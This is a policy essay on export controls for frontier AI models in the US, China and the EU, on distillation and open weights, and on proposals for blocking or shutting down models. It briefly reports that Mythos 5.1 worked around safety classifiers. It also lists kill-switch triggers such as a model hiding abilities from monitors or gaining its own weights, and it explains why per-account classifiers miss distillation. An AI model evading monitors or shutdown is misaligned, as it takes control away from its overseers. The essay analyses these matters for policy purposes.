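Anthropic's lead over other American companies is also short. OpenAI's warning about Astra came four months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. This short lead matters less for export controls than the Chinese models do, because the US government can restrict OpenAI as easily as Anthropic.

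A control can also make substitutes more attractive. The day after the June order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted one that offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to American policy. The order gave Z.ai a strong selling point, but it can't have caused the laboratory to build GLM-5.2, because training a model takes longer than a day.

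### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can use distillation to catch up without obtaining any weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of similar conduct. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, he said the company had used a platform designed to evade detection and export-controlled Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand.

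Anthropic's figures help explain why such campaigns are hard to stop. They work out at about 670 exchanges per account:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670

A busy programmer can easily send that many questions. The individual questions may also look ordinary, since a laboratory that wants to copy a model's coding ability will ask it to write code. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time therefore has little evidence of copying, and the developer has to notice that thousands of accounts are asking similar questions or paying in similar ways.

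To counter distillation, Anthropic refuses service to some countries, checks accounts, and runs a classifier for distillation attempts on Fable 5. Its 30-day record of conversations should also help it connect accounts that seem unrelated. These measures do little against a reseller that mixes a laboratory's questions with those of ordinary customers, unless Anthropic can make the reseller identify its customers.

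The cyber classifiers probably help too, though Anthropic built them for another purpose. When someone asks Fable 5 for an exploit, the answer usually comes from an older Opus model, so a lab that collects these answers learns what that model can do. Getting Mythos 5's exploits would require an account with fewer safeguards. But a lab could copy Fable 5's general programming skill and train its own model to write exploits.

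Even successful distillation lags behind the original model, because nobody can copy a model's answers before they have access to it. Limiting a new model to vetted users for a few months therefore delays copying as well as misuse. How much the delay matters depends on how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from distillation, which outsiders can't easily tell from the finished models.

The US government has considered stronger penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property. American firms often need a licence to supply companies on that list, so a listing could cut off Moonshot's access to chips and software, but it wouldn't remove copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

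Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese labs train on American models' answers. This is a serious problem for any argument based on ownership. It weakens the security argument less, since a government can want to slow the spread of hacking ability regardless of who owns the text. Using thousands of false accounts is also wrong for reasons unrelated to copyright.

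### After the weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall them. The same Lawfare article cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and easily.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. A government that wants to act before a foreign laboratory publishes a model has roughly these options:

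| Point of control | What a government can restrict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Sales of lithography machines and other equipment | Older machines can make fairly good chips |
| Getting chips | Exports of finished processors | Smuggling, domestic chips and more efficient training |
| Renting chips | Data centres that serve the laboratory remotely | Front companies and small providers |
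| Copying other models | Access to closed models' answers in bulk | The questions can look like ordinary use |
| Publishing weights | Release by developers under its own jurisdiction | Foreign laboratories can publish anyway |

The first three options target resources that are harder to hide because a laboratory needs them in large quantities. These options are also imprecise. Restricting chips, for example, slows a laboratory's medical research as much as its work on hacking. Restricting publication would be more precise, but the United States can't impose that on Moonshot. It could restrict American companies that host Moonshot's models, but that would inconvenience ordinary customers much more than an attacker with a downloaded copy.

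American law has never controlled published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that even the AI Diffusion Rule left them out. A developer could therefore escape the control by publishing its model's weights. BIS could hardly have included published weights, given the exemption for published technology, and a ban would also have affected the many researchers and companies that use open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have since signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to a Lawfare article.

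In November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry that controlled closed model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This settles the rule's uncertain status.

### Two attempts to control software

According to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026), export controls have historically worked far worse on intangible goods than on physical ones. Encryption is the best-known example. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market software only with short, 40-bit keys, while American customers of the web browser Netscape could have 128-bit keys.

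A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle machines to decrypt a test message this way in eight days. Strong encryption was also spreading abroad. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, an email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon left the United States. Supporters later printed its source code in books, which the export rules didn't restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

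Blue Owl Group's *From PGP To ChatGPT* recounts that American companies complained of lost sales while foreign encryption products became more common, which made the controls harder to justify. The government greatly relaxed them in 2000. The controls probably kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for some years, which would have helped American intelligence agencies. But the weakened encryption made for export stayed in use much longer. In 2015 researchers found that many browsers and websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force supposedly secure connections, including those of Americans, to use them.

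The comparison with AI has limits, because one programmer could write PGP on a home computer, while training a model like Mythos 5 takes a large company and many chips. A government can therefore slow the development of rival models much more easily than it could slow rival encryption. The two cases look much more alike once a model's weights are public.

The second attempt concerned hacking tools. After the Arab Spring, it emerged that Western companies had sold spyware that helped governments abuse human rights. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added items related to "intrusion software" to their shared list. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) describes what followed.

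The European Union adopted the change fairly quickly. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, and companies and security researchers protested that it was far too broad. They feared it would restrict penetration testing and vulnerability reporting, the same kinds of work that Fable 5's cyber classifiers have sometimes blocked. Someone fixing a flaw might have needed a licence to send details of it to a colleague in another country.

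The government gave way in 2015, according to Korzak, but Hall (2016), in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, treats a March 1, 2016 letter from Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker as the final answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes Pritzker's announcement that the United States had proposed to eliminate the controls on technology for developing intrusion software. The other members agreed only to exemptions, in 2016 and 2017, for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The United States did not put the amended controls into its own rules until 2021, eight years after the original agreement.

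Spyware companies could avoid the controls by basing themselves in countries with looser rules or moving their offices there. Israel, which has a large technology industry, isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement and adopted less stringent rules on intrusion software. In 2021 journalists reported that several EU governments had apparently used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, without triggering any export controls. It is still hard to say how much spyware the controls stopped, because nobody has systematically gathered the figures on licence applications and refusals.

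An agreement on AI models would face a further obstacle in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members decide by consensus. Those members include Russia, whose military intelligence service was among the targets of the June order. China isn't a member. The United States and its allies could agree on controls among themselves, but the exemptions for defenders would need to be ready from the start.

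### The November 2026 rule on data centres

BIS's newest control targets hardware again. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. An interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere abroad. The rule also applies if the data centre's operator starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived, and it covers American chips inside foreign-made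 servers.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold works out at:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

That is enough chips to serve a large model to many users, but far too few to train a frontier model quickly. BIS adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between buildings. A laboratory might still rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers. Training one large model this way would be awkward because its chips need to exchange data constantly, but running finished models would be much less so.

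Unlike the June order, the rule restricts moving a chip or changing its use, so BIS doesn't have to argue that renting a chip over the internet is an export. Data centres that already serve these customers are the difficult case. They must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

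BIS also restored licence requirements for a wider group of countries and added five where it sees a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Exports to those five for qualifying companies with American headquarters don't need this licence, but the exporter must report them. A Malaysian cloud company therefore faces more paperwork than a qualifying American competitor operating in Malaysia.

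The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products to show people, and doesn't cover Chinese-made chips. It also depends on what the supplier knows, so buyers could use front companies to evade it. It doesn't restrict using hosted models such as Claude or downloading open weights. A Chinese laboratory that loses access to rented chips can still try to distil an American model and train the copy in China.

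The government's wider policy is also inconsistent. In January 2026 it reopened a route for selling H200s to China while Congress was considering limits on renting chips remotely, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described this as sending mixed signals. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which is unusual. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

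The rule could still slow Chinese developers, because it restricts foreign cloud computing, which the House Select Committee says they depend on. Kratsios said that Moonshot had accessed Nvidia servers through Thailand, one of the five added countries. How much the rule slows them will depend on how many licences BIS grants and how much computing power they can still rent from smaller providers.

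### What six months are worth

How much a six-month delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that they know about a set of flaws and that, each month, they repair a fixed share *p* of the affected systems that are still open to attack. After *m* months, the share still open is:

share still open = (1 − *p*)^*m*

Suppose also that attackers would get a capable open-weight model after six months without a control and after 12 months with one. The benefit of the control is the share of systems that defenders repair in between. These numbers are illustrative:

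| Repaired each month | Still open after 6 months | Still open after 12 months | Benefit of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 69% | 14 percentage points |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 25 percentage points |
| 25% | 18% | 3% | 15 percentage points |

The delay helps most for organisations that patch at a moderate speed, such as a hospital that needs several months to test and install each patch. Fast defenders have repaired most of their systems before the extra months begin, and slow ones do little with the time. Holding back Moonshot's next model therefore does little for a cloud company that updates its servers within days, or for the owner of a router that nobody ever updates.

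The calculation leaves out flaws that defenders haven't found yet. If defenders have a strong model and attackers don't, the extra months also let defenders find more of these flaws. If neither side has one, the flaws will still be there when attackers first get a strong model.

An export control can cancel its own benefit if it also takes the model away from defenders. Suppose defenders repair 10 percent of open systems a month with the best models, but only 5 percent without them. With no control, attackers get their model after six months, when 53 percent of systems are still open. With a control that delays attackers to 12 months but keeps defenders at the 5 percent rate throughout, 54 percent are still open when attackers get the model. The June order risked this kind of result because it shut out Glasswing partners along with everyone else. The November rule, by contrast, slows foreign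 laboratories without taking a model away from the people repairing the hospital's systems.

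## How do China and the European Union restrict frontier models?

American chip controls are mainly meant to slow China's developers. Since October 2026, China's government has also regulated what those developers send abroad. The European Union instead controls which models companies may offer in its market.

### What China has already put into force

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposed new export controls and imposed a duty that applied immediately. The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment.

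The immediate duty is registration. Anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list must first register with the commerce ministry, even if the export had already begun. It applies when:

- a Chinese owner transfers the technology to someone abroad;
- a Chinese owner licenses it for use abroad;
- its owner or actual controller becomes a foreign party;
- the ministry requires registration by notice or similar means.

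The exporter reports the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The announcement doesn't require exporters to wait for approval, so this reporting duty is much lighter than a licence requirement. The fourth case resembles an "is informed" letter because the ministry can single out a transaction, but the exporter then only has to fill in a form. The ministry says in 证券时报's *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术* that companies must judge for themselves whether they are covered.

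The third case was probably influenced by Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent whose company moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion. China's state planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. In the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) argues that the Manus case pushed officials to write clearer rules in advance.

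The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue as of early December, and the announcement sets no date for one. Companies must keep registering until the revised catalogue takes effect.

### Which models would need a licence

The draft's thresholds are in an annex, which 荣 summarises. A large model's core technology would be restricted, meaning that its export needs a licence, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

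- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights;
- its capability ranks in the global top ten.

Of these, the parameter count is the easiest to reach. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the usual estimate of training compute counts only those:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

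Training a hypothetical model that has 2 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion of them per token on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its total size. The top-ten condition is harder to apply because a model can enter or leave a ranking whenever another company releases something.

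Several current Chinese models exceed the threshold, according to published parameter counts. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives figures for Qwen 3.8 and Kimi K3, but it also wrongly attributes Mythos 5 to OpenAI, so its figures may be unreliable.

| Model | Parameters | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | About 3.5 trillion | Over the threshold; published version exempt |
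| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | About 2.8 trillion | Over the threshold; published version exempt |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Over the threshold; closed, so no exemption |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Restricted by its top-ten ranking alone; published, so exempt |

Chinese law would also restrict a model offered as a service if it was trained on what the law calls "important data". A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category, couldn't be exported at all.

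### What happens to open weights

Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, argues that this serves China's industrial strategy. Cheap, downloadable models attract foreign users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had built over 100,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. China would lose much of this benefit if it banned laboratories from publishing weights.

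Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described closed-door talks since June, led by China's commerce ministry and involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China. At a Shanghai conference in July, laboratory leaders reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The report suggests that the consensus for open weights may be less durable than they believed.

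The draft is much closer to the mild end. It does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. For new releases, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences that would allow export almost as soon as the developer files. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download while the draft was still open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*.

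Even with automatic licences, the draft would apparently require Moonshot to file before publishing Kimi K3's successor, whereas American rules exempt published weights. The government would therefore learn about each of the strongest models in advance. If it later wanted to keep one in the country, it could stop granting the licence automatically, without creating a new control.

The draft would also regulate publication less strictly than a private sale. If Baidu wanted to install ERNIE 5.0 on a Saudi customer's own servers, it would need an ordinary licence, because that is overseas deployment of a restricted model. If it published the same weights for everyone, including the customer, it would qualify for an automatic licence. This distinction makes more sense if the aim is to stop foreigners from quietly buying China's best technology, as Meta tried to do with Manus, since it would do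 little to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

The draft doesn't cover hosted access. The spokesperson's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and it doesn't when a foreigner uses a Chinese model through an API, app or website. Lutnick took the opposite position in June, but most American lawyers read US law roughly the way China reads its draft. China also has a commercial reason for its reading, because its companies want foreign customers.

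The location test is hard to apply when a laboratory trains abroad. Asia Society reports that Chinese frontier training still relies largely on advanced international chips, which laboratories access through offshore partners. If a laboratory trains a model in Malaysia, the weights are created outside China, though some of the code and know-how must have left the country first. The draft would provide automatic licences for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, but a rented centre might not qualify.

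### Agents and hacking tools

An agent's technology would be restricted if it reaches any one of several performance levels. One is the ability to split a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 percent accuracy in the splitting and 90 percent success on each subtask. That is less demanding than it sounds. If every subtask has to succeed and failures are independent, the agent would finish a 20-step job only about 12 percent of the time:

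0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

The other levels are to run at least 60 agents together and to choose correctly among at least 200 outside tools, each with its own accuracy requirements. 荣 thinks office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could all qualify. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

A separate rule covers agents that both make fast decisions in changing situations and beat 90 percent of humans at standard games. The rule is aimed at military uses, but the software behind Tencent's and NetEase's game-playing AI might also meet its conditions.

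The draft divides cybersecurity uses much as Anthropic does. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and mutating it (altering it so that defences no longer detect it). It would require a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, so a tool that found wolfSSL's missing length check would need one. A tool that wrote the certificate forger is harder to classify, because a forger that a maintainer uses to confirm the flaw isn't obviously malicious.

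The draft also controls tools and methods, whereas classifiers control answers. If someone in Toronto gets a hosted Chinese model to write the forger, no restricted technology has left China, and only the developer's own safeguards could prevent it. A larger question is whether the draft covers general-purpose models, the strongest of which can write malware and find flaws without being built for either. If the ministries counted such a model as malicious-code technology, its export would be prohibited outright. The draft's generous treatment of open releases suggests that the ministries mean specialised tools.

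### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Chinese figure, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them against attack, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

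Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and then evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, using an API or, if necessary, the source code. A panel of scientists can also alert the Commission to a risk. The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

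A provider that refuses to comply, or that breaches its duties intentionally or negligently, faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, a substantial fine but perhaps not enough to make it give up a profitable model.

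These powers protect people in the EU from a model, and they don't depend on anyone's nationality. The Commission could have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in France while leaving it available in Canada. The Act gives the Commission no power to compel a foreign company to supply a model, so it couldn't have made Anthropic keep Fable 5 available in France in June.

With an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, the Commission could act against Moonshot and against cloud companies that offer the model to Europeans, but not against downloaded copies.

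### Compared with the June letter

The three governments need different things before they can act:

| | US letter of June 2026 | EU AI Act | China's draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that two named models reach foreign military intelligence | Breach of a duty, or a systemic risk in the EU | Transfer abroad of a technology on the list |
| Evidence | An assessment that officials did not publish | Documents and the Commission's own evaluation | The exporter compares its technology with published thresholds |
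| Procedure | Letter with immediate effect | Hearing first, except in urgent cases | Registration now; licences once the catalogue is final |
| Appeal | Narrow court review | EU courts | Administrative review or a Chinese court |

The most important difference for a developer is the right to a hearing. The Act borrows its procedural rights from EU product-safety law, under which officials must state their exact grounds and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond. Ten working days from Friday, June 12, would have given Anthropic until June 26, by which time it had nearly finished the classifier that ended the dispute. The Commission may also hold a structured dialogue with a provider and make the provider's commitments binding, whereas Anthropic's four commitments to Washington depend mostly on goodwill.

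Because the procedure includes evaluation, the Commission would also have had a stronger basis for testing Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same things. The law still leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion. An order to reduce a risk requires a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation, but an order to withdraw a model need only be necessary and appropriate.

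In an emergency the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards, so a European shutdown could be sudden too. The company can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but it stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The courts can also cancel, lower or raise a fine. In the United States, by contrast, the 2018 export act excludes most ordinary court review.

Developers can most easily tell in advance whether China's draft applies to them, because they can count a model's parameters before signing a contract. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said that registration goes beyond ordinary technology transfers and could affect investments and corporate deals. In the same article, Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society warned that the United States might respond with its own restrictions.

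### Reactions to the June cutoff

British and French politicians called for sovereign AI after the June order. It will take years to build, and most of the chips for it come from American companies under American licences.

Substitutes such as Sakana's model and the one that Rio de Janeiro's city government built on Qwen appeared much sooner. How independent a substitute makes its user depends on what the user holds. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off Rio's copy. But Rio didn't train the underlying model, so to get the next Qwen it will need Alibaba to publish the weights and, under the draft, China's commerce ministry to grant the automatic licence.

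A hospital that moved from Fable 5 to a Chinese company's hosted service would gain less than one that ran downloaded weights on its own machines. The draft does not restrict such hosted services, but the hospital would still rely on a foreign server that its operator could shut off, and it would be sending its requests to China. Running the weights itself avoids both problems, if the hospital can afford the hardware and accepts a model somewhat weaker than the best American ones.

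China has used the draft to court countries with these worries. The commerce ministry's spokesperson promised easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for training, shared technology and joint rule-making. The spokesperson also promised support for developing countries that want to build up their own AI. The talks that led to the draft began in the same month as the American order, though the restrictions Chinese officials were discussing would have left foreign users worse off.

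## Who should decide on restrictions, and by what procedure?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a day after Amazon's warning, and his department decided when to lift the restriction. At least one senior Pentagon official wants to keep that power available for use against other companies. Other proposals would leave the decision to developers, or have Congress decide who may restrict a model, on what evidence and for how long.

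### Voluntary testing

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that left the release of new models to their developers. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

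The developer can also decline. The order gives officials no power to delay the release, even if they find something alarming during the 30 days. Trump presented this light approach as a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing.

Developers know their own models best, and they can usually fix a flaw faster than an agency can write an order. The main companies have also cooperated so far. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

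A developer that holds a model back loses customers to a rival that doesn't, while most of the benefit of its caution goes to other people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls the present race between a few companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers may refuse to take part, the NSA may define covered models too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

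The arrangement is also less voluntary than it looks. Section 3 of the order rules out using that section to create mandatory licensing, but it doesn't limit what officials do under other laws, such as export law. Companies also can't enforce the order against the government, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it on June 12. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October the administration still hadn't published its framework for the reviews, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

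### Export orders as a stick

*Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) describes an October interview in which Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls are an appropriate way to back up the voluntary system with pressure on AI labs. He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, and handles the government's relations with AI companies.

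Michael's main argument is speed. He said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model, and that people can count on Trump "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue". The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., so by his account Anthropic refused no earlier than about 3:20, about 50 minutes after the reported ultimatum expired. This timing is compatible with what both sides have said about the day.

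If a jailbreak were giving criminals working exploits, acting within two hours would be much better than acting within two weeks. An export order also lets officials act on intelligence they can't publish. However, nobody outside the government had to confirm that Amazon's flaw was serious before the June order took effect, and Anthropic had no right to a hearing. The order's legal basis was also doubtful, and a court could strike down the next such order in the middle of a real emergency.

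Personal hostility makes the problem worse. Rasser recalls that Michael had called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Rasser doesn't claim that the June order was retaliation. The government lifted it within 18 days, once Anthropic had a fix, which is some evidence that it wasn't. But when officials have publicly insulted the head of a company and then publish no findings, outsiders can't tell whether an order against that company is justified or retaliatory.

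### A legal power to block models

Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop a release, but under a law written for the purpose. On June 10, two days before the order, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the accompanying framework, which would let the government "block or deter" deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would publish summaries of their own tests and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of them. Fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

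Amodei asked for a blocking power, then protested when the government used one. These positions are consistent if he objects to the procedure. In June, officials described their evidence to Anthropic only verbally, whereas under the framework an outside evaluator would already have published a review of the developer's tests.

In November Amodei added proposals for rules on what happens inside a company. One would legally require embedded evaluators, an idea the White House has also supported. Another would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, so that a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Export law could hardly impose this wait, because a company can use a model to train its successor without any foreigner having access to either.

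Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. One objection is that strict rules could protect the companies already in the lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Michael has described companies that ask the government to stop them so that rivals don't get there first. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

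Anthropic's reply is that small companies would be exempt. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This protects start-ups, but it does less for a challenger that has just crossed the line. Suppose that compliance costs $20 million a year whatever a company's size:

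| Annual AI revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 4% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% |

A large developer can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs smaller competitors proportionately more. Companies that publish model weights also have another problem, because an evaluator would have to be satisfied in advance about everything anyone might do with the weights.

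These are good reasons to check who benefits from each requirement, but a rule can benefit Anthropic and still be justified. The framework also partly addresses Karpf's criticism, because it would move the final decision on dangerous models from Amodei to the government.

### An emergency shutdown power

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in July. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to keep the technical ability to cut off particular users, stop a model from answering, or shut it down. It would cover systems whose training used over $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

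The secretary of homeland security could order any of these measures after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
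- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- people lost control of the system, for example because it pursued a goal of its own or got access to its own weights.

Only the second requires actual damage. The cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers for Anthropic's own staff might therefore qualify, although the response would have to be proportionate. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, which is over a third of daily revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

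The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a rejection. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one.

The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order, because Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do what they asked and nobody reported damage or a model out of control. It might not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began during a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill exempts testing and covers only systems offered to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the draft on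 Lieu's website is dated July 13, more than a week before the disclosure, which may explain the gap.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attacks the whole idea as policy inspired by science fiction. A sudden shutdown could do real harm if a hospital or power company depends on the model. The bill requires the secretary to consider that risk when writing the rules, along with milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version, but not to act on either. A company also can't switch off copies of a model that people run themselves.

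### Remedies short of a shutdown

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wants an independent agency with a range of remedies. He would build it around CAISI and match the response to what its reviewers find:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access, better logging |
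| High-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, other agencies brought in |

The agency would normally review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported a serious threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, followed by a written decision within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

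Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough, even though developers probe their own products for months, because the agency would check one specific claim against tests it had already run on the same model. That seems reasonable for Amazon's report, since anyone who had it could try the same problems on other models within hours. The argument is weaker for a long attack by an agent, which may take days just to reproduce.

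Rasser's timetable could also have been slower than what actually happened. Amazon warned officials on the evening of June 11, so the first check would have ended on June 14 and the final decision could have come in mid-July, whereas Lutnick lifted the order on June 30. The advantage of Rasser's plan in June would have been a milder remedy. If the agency had classed the flaw as a narrow jailbreak, Fable 5 would have stayed online while Anthropic trained the new classifier.

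Rasser expects the 30-day review before release to add little delay, because it would run alongside the developer's own testing. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November, on average about 76 days apart. If each review instead came after the developer's testing, it would take up well over a third of the average gap between releases, and defenders would also have to wait for the better model.

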